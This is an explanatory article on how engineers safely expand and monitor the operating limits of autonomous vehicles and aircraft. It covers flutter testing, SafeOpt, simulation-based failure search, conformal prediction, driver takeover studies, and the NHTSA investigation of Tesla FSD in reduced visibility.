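NASA used this method on the X-56A, a small remotely piloted aircraft with very flexible wings, to study *flutter*. In flutter, the air flowing past a wing feeds energy into its vibrations, which can grow until the structure breaks. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes 31 flights that extended the tested speeds from 60 to 120 knots. The team raised the speed by 10 knots at a time, then by 5 knots at a time once the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed.

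At each new speed, the team moved the outer wing flaps by 1 to 1.5 degrees for a quarter of a second and watched how quickly the resulting motion died away. Testing continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04, the value at which each oscillation is about 22% smaller than the one before. Pilots then checked the handling, and engineers analysed the recordings to judge whether the control system would still have enough stability margin at the next speed.

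These deliberate disturbances provided much more information than smooth flight would have. A driver on an empty snowy road can similarly test the grip by braking briefly, but has to brake hard enough to make the tyres slide. The X-56A team could stay further from the limit because damping falls measurably before flutter begins.

The engineers combined the frequency and damping of the vibrations into a single stability measure, fitted a curve to it and extended the curve to zero, where flutter should begin. Predictions from low-speed data alone were far off. Once the team had data from within 10 knots of flutter, the prediction was accurate to within 1 knot. Flutter began at 111 to 114 knots, depending on the fuel load.

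An active control system suppressed the flutter, so the team could fly past the speed where it began. To observe the flutter, they froze the controls for a few oscillations at a time. At about 2 knots past the onset, the motion was approaching the test limits by the third oscillation, and they did not freeze the controls at any higher speed. Without the control system, a single 5-knot increase could have taken the aircraft from stable flight to well beyond that speed.

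Small steps do not help if the starting point is unsafe. Lockheed Martin had already lost a nearly identical aircraft on its first take-off with the flexible wings.

NASA's experimental X-59, designed to fly supersonically without a loud boom, went through the same process in 2026. By late April it had made nine flights and reached about 95% of the speed of sound, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it first flew supersonically on 5 June. A week later it reached 1.4 times the speed of sound at 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). NASA's project manager, Cathy Bahm, said that each test point had validated the team's models and predictions. That agreement justifies a short step beyond the tested speeds but is much weaker support for a long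 one, as the early flutter predictions for the X-56A show.

### SafeOpt and its safety guarantee

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best value of a setting, such as the speed at which a car takes a bend, while trying never to test an unsafe one. In this example, the margin at speed x is the distance in metres between the car and the outer edge of the road, and it has to stay at or above zero.

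1. Engineers supply at least one speed that they already know to be safe.
2. The algorithm fits a *Gaussian process* to the margins measured so far. This is a statistical model in which similar speeds tend to have similar margins. For every speed it gives an estimate m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the tested speeds and larger further away.
3. It calculates a cautious estimate of the margin, ℓ(x) = m(x) − βσ(x), where β determines how cautious the estimate is.
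4. It certifies a new speed x′ if ℓ(x) − L|x′ − x| is at least zero for some speed x that it has already certified. L is a *Lipschitz constant*, an upper limit on how much the margin can change for each 1 m/s of speed.
5. It considers the certified speeds that might be the best and those that might help to certify more. It tests the one with the most uncertain margin, then repeats the process from step 2.

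Suppose the cautious estimate of the margin at 20 m/s is 3 metres, and the engineers set L at 0.5 metres per m/s. At 26 m/s, the worst-case margin is 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so the algorithm certifies every speed up to 26 m/s. But suppose the margin shrinks by 0.5 metres per m/s only up to 24 m/s, when the tyres begin to slide, and by 2 metres per m/s after that. The margin is then 1 metre at 24 m/s and zero at 24.5 m/s. At 26 m/s the car would leave the road by 3 metres, even though the measurement at 20 m/s was correct.

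The algorithm might well choose 26 m/s for its next test. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which adapted SafeOpt to small drones, explains that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, which makes exploration efficient. But this also means that an error in L can matter at the first step.

When L is 2, the true maximum slope, the car reaches the edge without crossing it. The table assumes that measurements are exact and that each test is run at the highest certified speed.

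| Speed tested | Measured margin | Highest speed then certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m/s | 3.00 m | 21.5 m/s |
| 21.5 m/s | 2.25 m | 22.6 m/s |
| 22.6 m/s | 1.69 m | 23.5 m/s |
| 23.5 m/s | 1.27 m | 24.1 m/s |
| 24.1 m/s | 0.80 m | 24.5 m/s |
| 24.5 m/s | 0.00 m | 24.5 m/s |

The steps become smaller as the margin shrinks, like the change from 10-knot to 5-knot steps in the flutter tests. An even higher L would also be safe, but the car would need more tests to get as far.

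Sui and colleagues proved that, if the assumptions hold, SafeOpt has a high probability of never testing an unsafe setting, and the user chooses that probability in advance. It also gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall, because SafeOpt will not cross an unsafe range to reach a safe one on the other side.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantee depends on knowing L before the tests begin, but the steepest slope may lie in the untested part of the range. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that estimating L from data requires tests that must themselves be safe. Grip is especially awkward because the curve may become steep just where the tyres start to slide. An engineer can use physical knowledge or a simulation to choose L, and can set it high as a precaution, but the guarantee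 is then only as reliable as that choice.

Choosing β is a separate problem, because the theoretical formula for it requires an upper bound on how complicated the unknown function is, which is hard to derive from practical knowledge. The formula is also often so cautious that it can prevent any exploration, so most people set β at 2 or 3. SafeOpt needs its ranges to hold for every setting and every round of testing at once. A range of two standard deviations contains a single normally distributed value about 95% of the time, but the chance that 20 independent values all fall within their ranges is only 39%. This example exaggerates the problem, because neighbouring settings are not independent.

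Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β set at 2, and it tested at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of the runs. They had given it the right kind of Gaussian process and a slightly cautious value of L, calculated from the function itself, so a real application could easily do worse. However, this was only one function. In a related test on 100 functions, the ranges failed for an average of 27% of data sets, but this share varied enormously from function to function.

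Their alternative, LoSBO, uses L and a known maximum measurement error, rather than the Gaussian process, to decide what is safe. Engineers may find these easier to judge, because L has a direct physical meaning. But LoSBO would also have certified 26 m/s in the example if someone had set L at 0.5.

Later work has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of measurement error but still assumes a known bound on the function's complexity. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds that most practical applications still use a fixed β of 2 or 3. It lists successful uses on drones, walking robots and a car's steering controller, and concludes that this rule of thumb may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That seems fair for a small drone in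 a laboratory, but the developers of a car for public roads would have to justify the assumptions separately, because the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

### Learning from deliberate crashes

When crashes do little damage, a machine can learn its limits by crashing. In 2017, Dhiraj Gandhi, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta at Carnegie Mellon University flew a small drone into indoor obstacles 11,500 times. They labelled the camera images from the early part of each flight as safe and those from just before the collision as dangerous, then trained a neural network to tell them apart. The drone could then steer toward whichever direction looked safer. The crashes supplied examples of danger that recordings of skilled flying would have lacked.

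Current methods for tuning robots rely on fewer failures. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes algorithms that allow only a limited number of failures, and others for experiments that may end in a crash. A crashed run often provides no measurement of how well the setting performed, so some algorithms give every crash a fixed penalty, while others fill in a pessimistic value from the model or learn to predict which settings will crash. Fiedler and colleagues consider these methods better than SafeOpt when a crash does no damage, because bolder exploration can find better settings.

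Neither approach transfers directly to full-size vehicles. A drone can fly again after hitting a wall at walking pace, but a car that learns by hitting pedestrians causes the harm it is meant to avoid. The lessons can also be narrow, because learning what a wall looks like just before impact doesn't teach a drone about losing control in a gust of wind.

### How learning agents forget disasters

Even a machine that has experienced many failures may lose what it learned from them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed this in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their program used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each action and keeps learning from a store of recent experience. As the program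 gets better at avoiding disasters, the store contains fewer examples of them, and eventually none. Further training can then change the network until it no longer gives dangerous actions low reward estimates.

Lipton and colleagues' simplest test was a game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. Climbing higher earns more reward, but a player who climbs too far falls off the edge. The program quickly learned to stay on the hill. With further training, however, it began moving uphill from every position and fell off again. Its recent experience encouraged this, because more height had always brought more reward. Lipton and colleagues compare the problem to a self-driving car that has to hit pedestrians occasionally to remember to avoid them.

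Their remedy was a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability that the current state will lead to a disaster within a set number of steps. Its record of dangerous states is permanent, which is practical because disasters are rare. The learning program receives a penalty of λF, where F is the fear model's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the hill game, every program with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 attempts. Showing the original network more of its past disasters did not help.

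The fear model also had to predict danger early enough for the program to avoid it. When Lipton and colleagues trained programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, some runs with a short horizon still produced many failures. In those runs, the fear model had signalled danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. They therefore extended the horizon to 20 moves. Programs with a fear model also did better on three Atari video games than programs without one, but in one of the games, *Seaquest*, the program scored more points while losing lives about as often.

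Half of the fear model's training examples are dangerous, whatever the true base rate, so its output is not a calibrated probability. If only 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous in use, an output of 50% corresponds to a probability of about 0.1%, and an output of 90% to about 0.9%. This may not matter for a penalty whose size the designers adjust by trial and error. But a designer would have to correct the output for the base rate before using it to decide when a car should brake.

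Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward is lost by adding the penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy is in dangerous states for at most a fraction ε of the time, the average loss is no more than λε. In the hill game λ was 40, so if the best strategy was near the edge 1% of the time, the bound allows an average loss of up to 0.4. The guarantee is therefore most useful when performing well rarely requires going near danger, and of little use for a racing car, which is fastest close to the limit of its grip.

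Researchers are still developing the idea. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) designs an internal reward inspired by the biology of fear and considers how memories of earlier encounters could set how strong the response is.

### Driving at the limit of grip

A tyre can lose grip without the car crashing, so a racing car can safely gather the examples of slipping that an ordinary car lacks. In *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025), the software detects when the car is slipping and takes the friction coefficient μ to be the highest ratio of horizontal force to weight recorded while the car was not slipping. Like the estimate from gentle braking, this is a lower bound, but it is closer to the true value because a racing car drives near the limit of grip.

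The method does not need a model of the tyres, so errors in their assumed stiffness cannot affect it. However, it gives an average for all four tyres and could miss a patch of ice under one of them. Because its estimate is a maximum over every moment without slip, it also cannot fall when rain begins. The software would have to discard its old measurements whenever the surface changed, which is easier on a track than on a public road.

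In 2019, Alexander Wischnewski and colleagues used a variant of safe exploration to bring an autonomous racing car gradually closer to its handling limit. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, they reported safety violations and traced them to wrong settings in the Gaussian process.

Ojala proposes learning from a drive's occasional slides after the drive is over. The method, FrictionMap, keeps only the moments when slip exceeded 15%, by which point the tyre should have reached its maximum force. It calculates μ at those moments and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the values in between. In the simulation, its average error was 0.05, about half that of the best method that worked during the drive. Cars could share these maps, so that a car could slow down before a bend where another had slid.

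The evidence for FrictionMap so far comes from one simulated drive. Ojala made the simulated driver accelerate, brake and steer sharply so that the tyres often reached their limit. He expects the method to do worse with ordinary driving. Sharing measurements between cars would partly make up for this, because even if only one car in a thousand slides on a given stretch, there would be many slides on a busy road. But a measurement from early morning may be badly wrong by noon, after the ice has melted, or the following night, after it has formed again.

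### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets engineers cross the limit as often as they like, but random tests of a good system may never reach it. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of an automated truck made by Torc Robotics. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. The simulator adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position, and the errors tend to be larger when the vehicle is further away. At 50 metres, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres.

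The truck never collided in 2,000 simulations with random errors, which took 26 hours. By the rule of three, this result excludes only a collision risk above 0.15% per cut-in, and a risk of 0.15% would be far too high for a truck that meets many cut-ins. A simple academic model of driving crashed in 40.1% of its random tests.

The researchers then used two methods that search for failures. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to choose the errors. The program earns the highest reward when the truck collides after fairly likely errors. If there is no collision, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance between the vehicles at their closest. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* starts with random sequences of errors and keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. It then trains a generative model, similar to those that produce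 images, to create more sequences like them, and repeats the process.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors in each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | No failures |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 |

Each search also needed 1,000 training runs, so counting only the 300 test runs overstates the saving over random testing. But both searches found collisions that 2,000 random runs had missed.

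The 94.6% figure measures how good the search was at causing collisions, not how often the truck would crash. The errors the search used were extremely improbable. The two log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁶⁰⁰ in probability density, although some of this may reflect differences in how long the runs lasted. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and much more likely. In four of the nine, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

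### From simulated failures to a crash rate

*Importance sampling* can in principle turn the results of a search into a crash rate. Each failure is weighted by p/q, where p is the probability of the errors in that run occurring in normal use and q is the probability that the search would choose them. Suppose a dangerous pattern of errors normally occurs once in 100,000 cut-ins, but the search chooses it half the time. The weight is then 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If 90 of 300 simulated runs end in a collision, all with this pattern, the estimated crash rate is 90/300 × 0.00002, or 6 per million cut-ins. Random testing would need about 170,000 runs, on average, to produce one such crash. Warner and colleagues report how often each search caused a collision, but do not use such weights to estimate the truck's crash rate.

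Such an estimate would be very sensitive to p, because collisions come from unusually large errors. A normally distributed error has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding four standard deviations in one direction. If the sensor's true standard deviation is 25% larger than the simulator assumes, that threshold is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, and an error is about 22 times as likely to exceed it.

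Warner and colleagues avoid measuring the real errors by treating their assumed distribution as an upper limit that the errors of the truck's sensors must not exceed. A truck with better sensors should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a sensible way to test a requirement, but it covers only errors in the measured position of a vehicle that the truck has detected, not vehicles that the sensors miss. The researchers note that real sensor errors have complex, skewed distributions and that they have not explored the gap between the simulator and the road.

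Because of that gap, some of the simulated collisions may depend on patterns of error that no real sensor produces, and preventing them could make the truck brake needlessly. Other failures may come from things the simulator leaves out, such as an unexpected loss of grip, and no search of the simulator will find those. The flight simulators used for stall training had a similar gap.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried different settings for adaptive stress testing on the same truck software. With most settings, the search caused collisions in more than 90% of runs. With a learning rate several times higher or lower than the default, it caused them in only 3%. An engineer who had tried only one of those learning rates might have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash than it was.

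The simulated collisions still help engineers decide what to examine next. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to group the failures from adaptive stress testing into three typical patterns of error, and each pattern caused collisions again when they replayed it in the simulator. When they moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, the trained search program caused a collision in every run. Engineers could feed the same errors to a real truck on a closed track, with a soft dummy vehicle cutting in ahead of it. If the truck hit the dummy, this would show that the weakness was not just a product of the simulator.

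## How a system detects its own degraded performance

Software that has passed thousands of simulated tests can still encounter low sun, a dirty lens or a worn steering joint on the road. *Degradation* is a drop in the performance of a sensor, vehicle, piece of software or person below its normal level. A *monitor* is a component that checks a system while it runs and reports when the system's performance has become unreliable.

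A monitor has to detect poor performance without access to the correct answer. A camera system that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as it would for an empty road. Designers therefore measure something that usually accompanies poor performance, and the monitor fails when that measurement does not track performance.

### What monitors measure

The simplest monitors check the equipment. Software can test whether a camera delivers images on time, whether the picture is blurred, and whether the speed measured at the wheels matches the speed measured by satellite. These checks are easy to run and catch most broken hardware. They can miss cases where a working sensor cannot distinguish an object from its background, such as a pale truck against a bright sky. Comparing sensors also fails if several go wrong together. If two of three sensors freeze at similar readings, as two did on a Lufthansa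 A321 near Bilbao, a majority vote rejects the one that still works.

A *novelty score* measures how different the current input is from the training data. One common method measures how far the numbers a neural network computes for an image are from their training averages. If one of these numbers averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 would count as strange because it is four standard deviations away. But the score can flag safe scenes and miss dangerous ones. For example, the camera images from Mao and colleagues' toy car still looked normal when its controls were noisy.

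Engineers can also train several models on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This works when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models misses 10% of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100,000. But if half of each model's misses come from a gap in the training data that all five share, all five will miss the same 5% or so of pedestrians, with no disagreement to warn of the error.

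The fourth kind of monitor is a predictor trained on past failures or on moments when a driver intervened. It comes closest to measuring the risk of failure itself, but it depends on what people recorded. The records contain no examples of a new kind of failure, and a driver who takes over out of impatience adds a false example of danger. Most of the predictor's warnings may also be false, as with any alarm for a rare danger.

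False alarms can lead drivers to stop using the whole system. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said the car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear interstate for no apparent reason. The owner then stopped using the system for about a month.

### Looking inside a driving model

A driving network's internal numbers may contain information that its driving does not reveal. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for information about nearby vehicles using *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. If a probe does better than the same classifier trained on the raw input, the network has made that fact easier to extract.

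The researchers probed two driving models for where other vehicles would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of 12.5-metre squares around the car. One model had learned to imitate recorded human driving, and the other had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Before simulated collisions, the imitation model's signal about the vehicle it was about to hit was weak and scattered until the last ten steps, or one second. The other model showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is weaker.

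A car travelling at 30 m/s needs 65 metres to stop on a dry road. If a signal of degraded performance appears only one second before the car would hit a stationary vehicle, the car is 30 metres away, and an alarm based on that signal would come too late for braking to prevent the collision.

The study does not show how often the models detect danger this late, because it included only runs that ended in a collision. When a model detects a dangerous vehicle early, it probably avoids a collision, so that run is not in the sample. Using the signal as a monitor would also require knowing how it behaves on drives that end safely.

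Jeon and colleagues also edited the internal numbers to represent another vehicle in a different place. This sometimes corrected a wrong prediction and sometimes put the vehicle in the car's path. The car's plan, read out with another probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model. Better predictions could therefore lead to better driving, but the researchers had to know the correct position to supply it.

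The models, trained mostly on data from traffic, also drove worse and left the road more often when the researchers removed all the other vehicles from the simulation. An empty road should be easier to drive, so this result shows why it is hard to guess which conditions will degrade a model.

### How conformal prediction sets a bound

A monitor's output is more useful if engineers know how often it will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a bound with a chosen miss rate, and it works with any prediction model. For example, if software predicts how far a car will stray sideways from its planned path, engineers can use the method to set a bound that the car will exceed on only 10% of manoeuvres.

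1. They stop training the model, so that it no longer changes.
2. They run it on 99 manoeuvres that were not in its training data. For each one, they record the error, which is the actual deviation minus the predicted one.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 90th smallest, which in this example is 0.2 metres.
5. They add 0.2 metres to every new prediction. If the model predicts a deviation of 0.3 metres, the bound is 0.5 metres.

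If the next manoeuvre resembles the 99 old ones, the model's error on it is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which would make it no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, although a poor model gives a wide bound.

Conformal prediction needs more data to achieve a smaller miss rate. With 99 past errors, the lowest miss rate it can give is 1%, using the largest error as the bound. A miss rate of one in a million would need 999,999 past errors, so the method still faces the problem that serious failures are too rare to count.

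The 90% is also an average across conditions, so, like average calibration, it can hide a much higher miss rate on icy roads. It is an average over possible sets of past errors too. With only 99 errors, the true coverage of any one bound will typically be between about 87% and 93%.

The most important condition is that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose the past errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 metres, which gives a bound of about 0.45 metres above the prediction. If a worn steering joint then doubles every error, the car will exceed the bound on 55% of manoeuvres, while the software still reports a miss rate of 10%. This is a problem for a monitor, which is meant to detect such changes.

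### Predicting how well a damaged car can steer

One remedy is to include damaged vehicles among the past cases. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, did this in simulation for a research car that can steer, drive and brake each wheel separately. They combined 222 stretches of road in the German city of Braunschweig with 15 manoeuvres and 10 vehicle conditions, from healthy to severely limited steering or wheel power, for a total of 33,300 simulated runs. A neural network then learned to use the planned manoeuvre, the shape of the road and the remaining performance of each *actuator* (a motor that steers or turns a wheel) to predict a range for the car's largest sideways deviation.

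The range was meant to contain the true deviation 90% of the time. With a single correction for all roads, it did so in 90.8% of test runs overall, but in 94.3% of runs on straighter roads and only 84.8% on more curved ones. With a separate correction for each group, the figures were 90.5% on straighter roads and 90.8% on more curved ones.

This equalises coverage between straighter and more curved roads, but not between healthy and damaged cars. Reuter and colleagues considered grouping the runs by fault severity but got their best results with curvature. A car with badly damaged steering could therefore have coverage well below 90%, offset by higher coverage for healthy cars. Calculating a separate correction for each kind of fault would fix this, but each correction would need its own set of past errors.

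The prediction is useful because it comes before the manoeuvre. In one example, the car must pass a parked vehicle at 50 km/h and rejects any lane change with a predicted deviation of 0.675 metres or more. With heavily damaged steering, the predicted upper limit on deviation is 0.45 metres for the gentlest lane change and 0.87 metres for the sharpest, so the car can still change lanes gently. If no manoeuvre is acceptable, it stops in its lane. The method needs another component to identify which actuators are damaged, and it does not cover errors in the car's perception. The team has not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

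### When a correct warning comes too late

Many cars respond to degraded performance by asking the driver to take over, but drivers need time to do so. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers given a non-urgent request took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. A driver who takes five seconds at 30 m/s travels 150 metres before resuming control, which is farther than anyone can see in thick fog.

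In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a driver who is already in control on a dry road can stop within that distance from 28 m/s, but one who needs five seconds to take over can stop only from about 16 m/s. A monitor should therefore warn about the fog itself, because a warning about a vehicle hidden in it would come too late.

The stopping distance also depends heavily on what the car does while it waits for the driver. If it holds its speed of 30 m/s for five seconds and the driver then brakes hard, it needs about 215 metres to stop. If it slows at a moderate 3 m/s² during those five seconds before the driver brakes hard, it needs about 129 metres. If it brakes hard at once, it needs 65 metres.

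Drivers may also control the car less well just after taking over. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision when avoiding an obstacle.

### Drivers who watched the road and did not act

A driver may get no request to take over. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 people spent 30 minutes on a Swedish test track supervising a car they believed was automated, though a hidden safety driver was controlling it. Researchers had told them to intervene whenever necessary and had given examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead.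 The participants' car did not brake or warn them.

At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in three seconds. A driver who braked hard on dry asphalt would have needed about 28 metres to stop, leaving about 1.7 seconds to react. The driver could also have steered round the object. Yet *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports that 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

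The thirty participants who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no earlier than the rest. Drivers who crashed were later at every stage of their response, and some hit the object without ever touching the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which almost all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions. A monitor that checks only where drivers are looking and whether they are holding the wheel could therefore have rated many of these drivers as ready.

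Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But they rated their trust after the event, and some may have rated it highly to explain to themselves why they had done nothing. They may also have learned more from half an hour of flawless automated driving than from the instructions, as happens when people learn about rare dangers from experience.

Other research suggests that response times vary too much for designers to rely on an average. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested how drivers responded when automatic steering failed without warning. Response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the drivers had to think about. A statistical model built from these results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. The law usually assumes that the driver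 can always take control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that drivers may not have enough time to regain awareness of the situation after a sudden failure, and that people assigning blame should take this into account.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

An NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, concerns both how the system detects degradation and how much time drivers have left to respond. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras. It added software to detect when conditions such as glare had degraded the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

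On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. That October, after four reported crashes in such conditions, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed that phase on 18 March 2026. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

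Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. An earlier alert could have prevented those crashes only if the drivers had responded. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. In its opening summary, the agency also raised concerns about the updated detection software and listed six more incidents to examine. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters, an engineering analysis is required before a recall.

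*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's letter to Tesla of 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure" and an "alleged defect", not a confirmed defect. The nine crashes show a way FSD may fail, but not how often it does. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The published figures also omit how far people drove with FSD in fog or glare, and how often it warned them in time.

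In its letter, NHTSA asks for much of the missing evidence, including how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system disengages. It also asks for the number of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and for the thresholds that trigger an alert. With these, the agency could check whether Tesla had reduced false alarms in a way that made the system miss more real degradation.

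NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver who is not looking at the screen could miss it.

The investigation also covers what drivers expect. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits or that they were responsible for intervening. It also raised a concern that one function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. The Swedish experiment gives some reason for these concerns, because many participants expected the car to act even after they received explicit instructions.

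Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. NHTSA had not found a defect at that point.

### Stopping and asking for help

A car without a driver needs another *fallback*, which is whatever happens when a system reaches its limit. Stopping keeps the car from running into anything, but other drivers can still run into it. On a slippery road at night, headlights may not reach far enough for an approaching driver to see a stopped car in time to brake. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance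 engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public record does not show whether a monitor or something else had stopped the cars.

When a Waymo robotaxi is uncertain how to proceed, it contacts a remote team that gives advice but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This avoids having to alert an inattentive driver, and a short wait on a city street usually does little harm. However, a staff member must be available to respond.

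On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

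If a remote team has ten people who each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, it can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars rarely wait long. At 25, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after an hour a car has to wait 15 minutes. A team large enough for the usual number of unrelated problems may therefore be too small when one cause affects the whole fleet.

Waymo told regulators that 829 of its cars were operating in the area affected by a power cut and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases, the car eventually continued without anyone having to retrieve it, so city officials assume that people had to retrieve cars as many as 64 times. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which gives these figures, also describes the effect on emergency services. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance,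 which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That seems right for the individual cars, since each was following a cautious rule, but the rule was part of the design. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

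ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so cars at dark signals don't need to request help. This removes one cause of requests from many cars at once, but an earthquake or a mobile network failure could be another. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes a city hearing where officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars.

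### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft need a fallback that does not depend on a person. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to respond to a warning. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 G, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

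False activations were a major concern because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. A system that interrupted them would be dangerous, and pilots would probably switch it off. The designers therefore made preventing collisions only their third priority, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the pilot can override it.

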